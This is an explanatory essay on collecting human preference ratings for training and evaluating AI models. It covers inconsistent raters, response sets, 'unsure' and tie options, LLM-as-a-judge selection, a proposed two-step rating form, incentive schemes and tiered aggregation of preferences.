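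A planned repeat measures the stability of ratings better because it includes people who answer consistently. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to compare the same pairs of AI responses without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. Under Converse's model, in which some choices are fixed and the rest are random, about 36 percent would be fixed. The true share could be higher, since people could also answer "about the same", which makes an accidental match less likely. With so few people, any such estimate is rough. Answers of "slightly better" were so unstable that the researchers tested their models only on pairs where people had called one response "much better".

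### Removing inconsistent raters

The harm ratings are more worrying than random scores for greetings because the inconsistent raters in PluriHarms were also more lenient. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. Most of these verdicts probably changed from "not harmful" to "harmful", since average scores rose.

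This shows that the choice of raters matters, but not that the new verdicts are better, since removing any group of raters will change some close verdicts. Selecting for consistency may also favor a particular kind of rater, because someone who scores every prompt near 100 will almost always look consistent. A rater can also be consistent in applying a standard nobody intended. If one person takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another takes it to mean "comforting", each may repeat their own scores perfectly while judging a different quality.

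Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters, or giving them less weight, would improve a reward model. They also found no way to screen out such raters in advance, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency.

The simplest alternative explanation for the inconsistency is inattention, which clearer instructions and better quality control would mostly solve. The researchers reply that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks and rated unambiguous items consistently, and that it varied with wording and content. This defends the Kanye West example better than the greeting, which is about as unambiguous as an item can be. Someone who sees nothing at stake in a greeting may click anywhere on the scale, and it is hard to tell whether they lack a preference or are saving effort.

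Another objection is that developers can already model noisy ratings, for example by estimating how reliable each rater is. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that different causes of noise need different remedies. A developer might discard a non-attitude, ask a better question to elicit a constructed preference, and fix the form if raters misunderstood it. Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that standard noise models are poorly suited to errors that lean towards leniency. This second point is weaker, because a model could include a leniency term for each rater. But that term would only adjust the rater's scores, not show whether the rater had a view.

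The researchers accept that repeating every item would be expensive, so they suggest repeating a small subset. They don't know how small the subset could be and still improve the data. They also concede that existing methods may work well enough if these problems are rare, and that human ratings may become less important as developers train models on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

### When a rater can defend two answers

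*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies raters whose view fits more than one answer. It compares forced choice with a format in which raters tick every answer they consider reasonable. The ticked answers are the rater's response set.

Suppose 100 people rate a chatbot's instructions for opening a lock without a key. Twenty of them think "harmful" is the only defensible rating, 30 think only "not harmful" is defensible, and 50 could defend either. If those 50 must choose one rating and 10 of them pick "harmful", the result is 30 votes for "harmful" and 70 for "not harmful". If 40 of them pick "harmful", the result is 60 votes for "harmful" and 40 for "not harmful", although nobody's view of the instructions has changed. With response sets, where raters tick every rating they could defend, 70 people tick "harmful" and 80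 tick "not harmful" in both cases.

A second crowd might have 30 people who consider only "harmful" a reasonable rating and 70 who consider only "not harmful" reasonable. It would also split 30–70, even though 70 people in the first crowd consider "harmful" reasonable.

An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), gives a general formula that also allows for mistakes:

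O = F(Eθ)

Here θ lists the share of raters who would give each response set if they were careful. E contains the probabilities that they tick a different set by mistake, F contains the probabilities of picking each answer from a given set, and O is the resulting split of forced ratings. In the example, θ is 20 percent "harmful" only, 30 percent "not harmful" only and 50 percent both. If a fifth of the raters who could defend both answers overlook "harmful", the shares become 20, 40 and 40 percent. If the raters who still see both answers then pick "harmful" a fifth of the time, O is 28 percent "harmful" (20 + 0.2 × 40).

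To run this calculation backwards, a developer who has only forced ratings would need to know how often people make mistakes and how they choose when torn. The developer could find out by having a smaller group answer in both formats. The formula also assumes that everyone with the same response set chooses between its answers in the same way. That would be wrong if, for example, torn parents chose "harmful" more often than other torn raters.

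Adding a "maybe" option to a yes/no question would record the same information as response sets if raters chose it exactly when both answers seemed reasonable. This is impractical for longer scales, because each possible response set would need its own option and a five-point scale allows 31. Response sets also share a weakness with the tie button, in that a rater who knows nothing about locks may tick both answers.

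### Choosing an automated judge

Guerdan and colleagues write mainly about developers who use a language model to rate the outputs of other AI systems ("LLM-as-a-judge"). To choose this model, a developer usually has several people rate a set of items, combines their ratings into one label per item, which is treated as correct, and picks the model that matches those labels most often. A model can then score lower for giving a different answer from people, even when both answers are reasonable.

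Some invented figures show how this can lead to the wrong choice. A company has 100 items. Sixty are clear-cut, and 40 resemble the lock instructions in the first crowd, where most people picked "not harmful" when forced to choose but 70 percent could defend "harmful". The company's policy is to block any response that at least half of people could reasonably call harmful, so it should block all 40. When in doubt, Judge A usually picks "not harmful", as people do, while Judge B often picks "harmful".

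| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear-cut items rated correctly, of 60 | 54 | 58 |
| Doubtful items where the forced rating matches people's, of 40 | 36 | 16 |
| Doubtful items where the judge's response set includes "harmful", of 40 | 8 | 34 |
| Total agreement by forced ratings | 90% | 74% |
| Total agreement on what to block | 62% | 92% |

A comparison of forced ratings would favor Judge A, which would let through 32 of the 40 responses the company wants to block. Judge A would also undercount harmful responses, making the chatbot seem safer than it is.

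In experiments with 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial language models, Guerdan and colleagues found that a judge chosen using forced ratings could perform worse than one chosen by their method, by 31 percent in the worst case. The size of the gap depends on what the developer wants the judge to do. The company in the example would have less reason to reject Judge A if it wanted to block only responses for which most people thought "harmful" was the only defensible rating.

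### People who are torn between their own values

Some people can defend two answers because the criteria are vague, and others because they care about two things that conflict. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) gives the example of a runaway trolley that will hit either 1,000 strangers or the rater's mother. Someone may want an automated system to save as many people as possible and also to protect family members, but have no way to rank the two. Someone choosing between an old sandwich and a plastic bag is in a different position, because they have no reason to care about either.

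To see what forcing an answer does to the data, Flanigan and Si simulated people who compared candidates for a scarce resource. Each candidate had five features, and a learning program estimated from each person's choices how much each feature mattered to them. When people were torn or indifferent, they chose in one of three ways. The table shows how much worse the program's later decisions were than the best available, as a percentage of the range from worst to best.

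| How undecided people chose | Average loss | Largest loss on any one decision |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed their most important feature that favored one side | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picked the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small, even though the program's estimates of what people valued were off by 14 to 24 percent of the largest possible error. A developer who only wants decisions that are usually good could therefore tolerate many forced answers, but they are a bigger concern for one who wants to explain what people value or avoid rare but serious mistakes. Picking candidates like oneself did the most harm because it pushed the estimates in a consistent direction, as a preference for longer responses would.

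In further simulations, the program needed considerably fewer questions when people could report being undecided. "I'm torn" is informative because it means the considerations on each side are nearly balanced. In most of these simulations, though, the program was given the threshold for how close the balance had to be before a person felt undecided. Real raters have different thresholds, which a developer would have to estimate. Being undecided seems common, since 18 of 20 people whose interviews Flanigan and Si examined showed signs of it on at least one of three questions.

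### Offering an "unsure" option

*Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (2016) points out that online labelers have a reason to guess if they aren't paid for answering "unsure". But paying for those answers leaves less of the budget for labels, so the option saves money only under certain conditions.

*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) combines an "unsure" option with something close to response sets. In the study, 480 people looked at images of digits, some handwritten and some generated by a neural network to be ambiguous. For each image, they answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. They could accept two digits and mark a third as unsure, or reject all ten if the image didn't look like a number.

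The researchers turned these answers into probabilities in two ways, counting "unsure" either as much as "yes" or half as much. If someone says "yes" to 4 and "unsure" to 9, the first method gives each digit 50 percent, and the second gives 67 percent to 4 and 33 percent to 9. They then averaged these figures across about six people per image and trained small neural networks on the results.

On handwritten digits that people had disagreed about, the best of three types of network was right 74.7 percent of the time when "unsure" answers had full weight in training and 73.7 percent when they had half. Training on only the most popular digit for each image gave 69.8 percent. Neither weighting was consistently better across the three types, so keeping people's doubt in the training data seems to have mattered more than its exact weight. Pavlovic and colleagues found that the larger benefit was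 in calibration, meaning the networks' probabilities came closer to the spread of human answers.

About 14 percent of people expressed doubt at least once about a typical handwritten digit, compared with 42 percent for a generated one. This suggests people used the "unsure" option where it was needed. Pavlovic and colleagues cite earlier research for the view that such an option does not encourage people to save effort. That view conflicts with Krosnick's findings on opinion surveys. The Pavlovic study can't settle this because everyone in it had the option.

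The pilot in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* also let everyone abstain. People who chose picked the direction that the paper's authors had recommended 61 percent of the time. Because there was no forced group, we can't know whether forced answers in the 13 cases where people abstained would have raised or lowered that figure. Three of the 23 pairs ended up with fewer than three judgments.

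McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, did compare people with and without such an option, but on moral choices that might guide an AI system rather than on AI outputs. Each person answered 15 questions about which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. One group of 60 people had to choose a patient, while another group of 62 could also answer "flip a coin".

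| | More popular patient | Less popular patient | "Flip a coin" | More popular patient's share of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced to choose | 751 | 149 | not offered | 83% |
| Coin flips left out | 581 | 74 | 275 | 89% |
| Coin flips split equally | 718.5 | 211.5 | counted as half-votes | 77% |

If the two groups were otherwise alike, and people who chose a patient would have made the same choice when forced, about 71 percent of the coin-flip answers would have gone to the more popular patient. Undecided people therefore seem to have leaned the same way as everyone else, but less strongly. Of the usual ways to handle blanks, discarding them overstates the majority in the forced result, and splitting them evenly understates it.

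Forcing these people to choose would show which way they lean, but that may not be what they think should happen. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who need a kidney and are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When forced to choose, people overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the patient who drank less, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. A system trained on the forced answers would learn to give the kidney to the patient who has one fewer drink a week, although most people would rather flip a coin.

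A larger survey by the same researchers suggests that people choose the coin for different reasons. The researchers fitted several models to the answers of 106 people who had chosen it at least once. For 29 of them, the best fit was a model in which people are undecided because the patients are too similar. For 22 others, it was a model in which both patients seem to deserve the kidney.

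## Designing a feedback task that records why a rater did not choose

McElfresh and colleagues had to fit models to people's answers to infer why they flipped a coin. A developer can ask raters why they did not choose, but some of the best-known feedback forms collect only part of this information, and many of the answers are never used in training.

### What published forms let raters say

Raters for Meta's Llama 2 chatbot had to pick one of two responses and then mark it as significantly better, better, slightly better or "negligibly better/ unsure". The last label covers both a rater who sees a tiny difference and one who can't tell which is better. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted 81 percent of the choices marked "significantly better" on helpfulness pairs, but only 55 percent of those marked "negligibly better/ unsure". In training, Meta required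 a wider gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses when the rating was stronger. But even a pair with the weakest rating had a chosen response, so training pushed that response's score above the other's.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, NVIDIA's researchers (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) deliberately left out a tie option to reduce "sitting-on-the-fence behavior" and make raters look harder for small differences. Raters could choose among six grades, from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, or answer "neither response is valid". The data give this choice some support, because when two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them 45.5 percent of the time.

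But ties came back when NVIDIA averaged the three most similar ratings of each pair and rounded the result. If two raters slightly prefer the first response and one slightly prefers the second, the average is −0.33, which rounds to zero. About 22 percent of pairs ended up at zero, and NVIDIA left them out of training. It also dropped 10 percent of tasks because even the three closest ratings were too far apart. After these steps, agreement between raters rose from 0.49 to 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Keeping the most similar ratings is bound to raise agreement, so the increase doesn't show that the remaining labels are more accurate.

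*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger NVIDIA dataset of about 40,000 pairs. Raters had the same options, but this time the guidelines told those who considered two responses tied to "slightly prefer the shorter one". If three raters all see a tie and follow that rule, their average is a slight preference for the shorter response, and the pair goes into training. A reward model can therefore learn to favor brevity from pairs in which nobody saw any other difference. This may offset raters' usual liking for long answers, but nobody can tell from the data which votes came from the rule.

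A single "neither response is valid" vote removes a pair from that dataset. In *PairPref* (2026), a test of when chatbots should use what they remember about a user, two raters checked the candidate replies. Both raters found no acceptable reply in 20 situations, and at least one found none in 46. Removing situations on one vote would therefore have excluded more than twice as many as requiring both votes.

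Other forms offer a tie. Raters in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) could choose "A is Better", "B is Better", "Tie" or "Both Fail". *MER 2026* (2026), a competition on recognizing emotions in video, let three raters per video prefer one of two descriptions or call a tie. It removed 620 of 1,000 videos because the raters did not reach a consensus, and one more because they agreed on a tie, which it treated as ambiguous. That left 379.

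Comparison sites have to decide how a rejection of both answers affects the ranking. Visitors to LMArena can vote for a tie or report that neither response meets their standards. A forum user in *Human level representation?* quotes rating code from the site's early days that counted either vote as half a win for each model. Under that code, two chatbots that both gave dangerous advice would have scored the same as two that both gave good advice. NVIDIA's *Arena*, a separate tool for comparing models, also counts a tie as half a win, but a "both bad" vote lowers both models' ratings. It also lets raters skip a comparison.

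In December 2024, Google reportedly stopped letting some of its raters skip tasks outside their expertise. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* describes earlier guidance that told contractors to skip tasks for which they lacked "critical expertise". The new version told them to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they didn't know the field. One contractor objected that skipping was supposed to pass the task to someone better qualified. Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that the ratings do not directly affect its algorithms. Both points are reasonable, but the new guidance works only if the note stays attached to the rating and somebody uses it.

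### A form in two steps

A better form would first offer six answers:

- A is better.
- B is better.
- They are equal: I understand both and would be equally happy with either.
- Both are unacceptable.
- I lack the knowledge to judge.
- The criterion is unclear.

On the second screen, raters who chose a response say whether it is slightly or much better, and everyone else has to say whether they lean toward A or B. The database stores the answers from the two screens, such as "lacks knowledge" and "leans B", in separate fields so that an analyst can exclude the lean and keep the reason.

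Every rater gets a second question because otherwise choosing a side would be the quickest way to finish. Requiring a lean also lets the developer compare leans with chance, as Sturgis and colleagues did with guesses about politics. The drawbacks are an extra click on every pair and some careless leans.

A developer should measure how accurate leans are on pairs with a known answer before deciding how much weight to give them. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the strength of preference in NVIDIA's larger dataset predicted agreement by a rater whose vote the researchers had held back. The correlation was about 0.3, but that doesn't establish what level of confidence "slightly better" represents.

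### Following 1,000 judgments

Suppose five raters judge each of 200 pairs, giving 1,000 judgments.

| First answer | Judgments | What the developer does with it | What the second answer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B is better | 790 | Trains the reward model on it | Strength of the preference |
| Equal | 120 | Trains on it as a tie, with a formula that allows ties | A check for shared biases |
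| Lacks knowledge | 50 | Sends the pair to a specialist | A measure of hidden knowledge |
| Both unacceptable | 30 | Counts a failure and requests new responses | Which response is less bad |
| Criterion unclear | 10 | Rewrites the instructions and asks again | Nothing until the criterion is clear |

A forced form would have recorded 1,000 votes without marking the 210 from raters who would rather not have chosen. A single "tie" button would have identified those 210, but it would have mislabeled 90 of them (43 percent) as ties.

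Suppose 72 of the 120 raters who answered "equal" lean towards the longer response. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4 percent of the time. The longer responses may be slightly better, or raters may favor length when they have nothing else to go on. The developer can find out by adding pairs in which the longer response merely repeats itself, and should keep counting the 120 answers as ties until then.

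The 50 judgments from people who lacked knowledge could come from as few as 10 pairs or as many as 50, so the cost of the specialists could vary fivefold. The developer can check the leans against the specialists' verdicts. If 33 of the 50 leans were right, their estimated accuracy would be 66 percent, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 52 to 78 percent. The developer would need several hundred such leans before giving them a weight in the pooled result.

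The 30 rejections could likewise involve from 6 to 30 pairs. If the developer discarded a pair after one such vote, as NVIDIA did, it would lose 3 to 15 percent of them. It is probably better to ask for new responses and keep the old comparison, because knowing which of two bad answers is worse can still help a reward model. Meta kept pairs in which both responses were unsafe, and they made up 35 percent of its safety data for Llama 2.

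### Safeguards and what they cost

Some safeguards have been tested on AI feedback. Developers use others but have not published a comparison, and the rest come from other fields.

| Safeguard | Main cost | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating some pairs | Fewer new pairs for the same money | Small tests on AI feedback |
| Pairs with a known answer | Experts' time, and some good raters fail | In use for AI feedback |
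| Pairs that nobody could judge | Wasted judgments, and raters may feel tricked | Trivia experiments |
| A minimum number of answers per pair | Extra raters for difficult pairs | In use for AI feedback |
| Sending pairs to specialists | Higher fees and longer waits | In use for AI feedback |
| A bonus that rewards justified abstention | Needs pairs with a known answer | Exams and crowd experiments |

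Repeating some pairs can show which answers are stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had called a response "much better" preferred it again three days later 74 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for "slightly better". These figures come from only 75 comparisons, so the difference could be chance. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend adding reworded pairs to help detect preferences that people construct on the spot, and random ordering to help detect satisficing. If one judgment in ten is a repeat, the 1,000 judgments would cover 180 pairs instead of 200.

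A developer can test raters before they start by giving them questions with known answers. *HPSv3* (2025) describes a model that scores AI-generated images by how much people are likely to prefer them. Before raters could help label its training data, they had to match professional artists' verdicts on at least 16 of 20 pairs. Someone guessing at random would pass about 0.6 percent of the time, but someone who is right on 80 percent of such pairs would still fail 37 percent of the time. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes checking users without experts by pairing a stronger model with a weaker one. Attentive users should favor the stronger model more often, while careless ones may pick either. A single vote is little evidence of a user's attention, because the weaker model sometimes gives the better answer.

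The task could include pairs that nobody could judge, such as two descriptions of an invented disease, to test whether raters admit ignorance. The idea comes from Bennett's trivia experiments. The test would work less well with raters who are allowed to search the web, since they could find out that the disease doesn't exist.

A minimum number of answers matters most when raters' lack of knowledge is concentrated in certain topics. If every rater has a 5 percent chance of lacking the knowledge, a pair with five raters will end up with fewer than three answers about once in 900 cases. On questions about drug doses, where perhaps 60 percent of raters lack the knowledge, that would happen 68 percent of the time. Adding more raters of the same kind would help only slowly, so these pairs should go to specialists. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, NVIDIA recruited raters with science degrees, programming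 experience or fluency in particular languages, and told its other raters to flag tasks that required real coding.

Skipping these precautions can be expensive as well. NVIDIA and its contractor excluded about half of all the annotations they collected for *HelpSteer2* (2024).

### Paying for an honest answer

Many projects pay raters a fixed amount however they answer. Participants in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), for instance, earned three dollars for a tutorial and ten pairs. Fixed pay doesn't directly reward one answer over another, but raters earn more per minute if they choose whichever answer is fastest to give.

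Paying for agreement creates a different problem. *Tuning the Diversity of Open-Ended Responses From the Crowd* (Lasecki, Homan and Bigham, 2014) describes a system for open-ended tasks in which workers could propose an answer, vote for someone else's or abstain. They earned a base amount, plus a bonus if they had proposed or voted for the winning answer. Under those rules, a vote could only add to a worker's pay, and the bonus rewarded backing the popular answer even when it was wrong.

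A developer could instead pay a flat fee for every pair and hide some pairs with a known winner among the rest. On the hidden pairs, a rater might earn a bonus of 20 cents for choosing the winner and nothing for choosing the loser. Answering "I lack the knowledge" would earn 9 cents, plus 5 cents if the rater leaned toward the winner. A rater with a probability p of being right would earn an average of 20p cents by choosing and 9 + 5p cents by abstaining, so choosing pays more when p is above 60 percent.

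| Chance of being right | Average bonus for choosing | Average bonus for abstaining and leaning |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 cents | 11.5 cents |
| 60% | 12 cents | 12 cents |
| 90% | 18 cents | 13.5 cents |

The hidden pairs should include some that experts consider equal, on which "equal" earns the full 20 cents. The logic is the same as in exams that give marks for blank answers, and raters' attitudes to risk will probably affect this scheme in the same way. It also can't be used for questions of taste, which have no known winner.

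### Pooling that can decline to rank

The method that pools raters' answers can also leave some items uncompared. *Selective Preference Aggregation* (Kadekodi, McTavish and Ustun, 2025) sorts items into tiers and ranks one item above another only if they are in different tiers. The analyst sets a limit τ, below one half, on the share of people whom any comparison may overrule. A may rank above B only if the share of people who do not prefer A, including those who see no difference, is at most τ. Within this limit, the method makes as many comparisons as possible.

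Suppose ten people compare three chatbot answers. Six prefer A to B and four prefer B to A. Nine prefer A to C and one sees no difference. Nine prefer B to C and one prefers C to B. With τ at 10 percent, A and B share the top tier and C is below them. With τ at 40 percent, the method ranks A first, B second and C third, and the analyst can report that placing A above B goes against the preference of four of the ten people.

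To find the tiers, the method draws an arrow from one item to another whenever more than the permitted share of people consider the first at least as good as the second. Two items go in the same tier if you can follow arrows from each to the other. So if A and B are contested, and B and C are too, all three share a tier even if everyone prefers A to C.

Kadekodi and colleagues tried the method on five datasets. With 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, it produced a complete order only when τ reached 48 percent, which means nearly half of the people could disagree with some of its comparisons. When the researchers removed 10 percent of the individual preferences, the method reversed none of its comparisons in any dataset, while standard methods sometimes reversed a few. The method is stable partly because it makes fewer comparisons. In a ranking of 175 computer science departments,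 it left at least 95 percent of pairs uncompared.

The researchers also used it to train a detector of toxic chatbot conversations on labels from five people, then compared the detector's predictions with the labels of 118 others. Its average error was 39.9 percent, compared with 44.5 percent with a standard voting rule. Guessing would give 50 percent. The raters could answer "unsure", but the researchers dropped those answers before pooling the labels.

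The method can handle missing answers in general much more cautiously by treating each one as "no difference", which counts against every comparison. Any ranking it still gives will hold however the missing people would have answered. Like Dominitz and Manski's bounds, which are equally cautious, this approach reveals little when most answers are missing. If 100 people work on a project and five judge each pair, the method counts the other 95 as possible objectors and puts everything in one tier.

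The method therefore suits a panel whose members each judge every item on a short list, such as five people ranking six versions of a chatbot. For ordinary training data, a developer could treat the five raters of each pair as the whole panel. With τ at 20 percent, A would beat B only if at least four of the five chose A. Pairs in which neither option got at least four votes would stay unranked, and the reasons raters gave on the form would help explain why.

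### A trial of the form

The two-step form combines parts that have worked separately, so a developer should test the whole form before relying on it. A trial would randomly assign raters to a version that forces a choice, a version that adds a single "can't choose" button, or the two-step form. All the raters would judge the same pairs of responses, including some that experts had checked in advance. The checked pairs should include some with equally good responses, some with two unacceptable responses and some where the popular answer is wrong.

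The main measure would be accuracy on every checked pair that has a winner, so skipping hard pairs would not raise the score. For the two-step form, the analyst would count choices and leans together. If these are as accurate as the forced answers, the form has recorded raters' reasons without losing information. If they are less accurate, the extra options may have made raters try less hard, as Krosnick's theory would predict. The equal pairs and the unacceptable pairs would show whether raters pick the right reason.

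*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a rule for the size of such studies: a researcher needs about 2.63/δ² judgments to have a 90 percent chance of detecting that one option beats another, where δ is the distance of the winner's share from one half. Comparing accuracy between two groups of raters takes more judgments. Detecting a rise from 70 to 75 percent would require about 1,700 independent judgments in each group. Judgments by the same person are not independent, so if each rater judged 20 pairs and their answers were mildly correlated (0.05), the trial would need about 3,300 judgments, or 165 raters, in each group.

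The developer would then train models on each version's data and have new raters compare their responses. By Lee's rule, detecting a 55–45 preference takes about 1,050 votes, not counting ties. If a third of the votes were ties, the developer would have to collect nearly 1,600. Detecting a 52–48 preference would take about 6,600 votes, again not counting ties, so a small trial that finds no difference would not prove the forms equivalent.

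The training method could distort this comparison, because only two of the versions produce data for a formula that allows ties. One round of training should use the same method for all three, and another should use the best method for each. Training results also vary by chance, so the developer should train several models per version. Each version should have the same budget instead of the same number of judgments. If the two-step form takes 20 percent longer per pair, it would get 17 percent fewer judgments for the money, so the recorded reasons would have to help more than the lost judgments would have.
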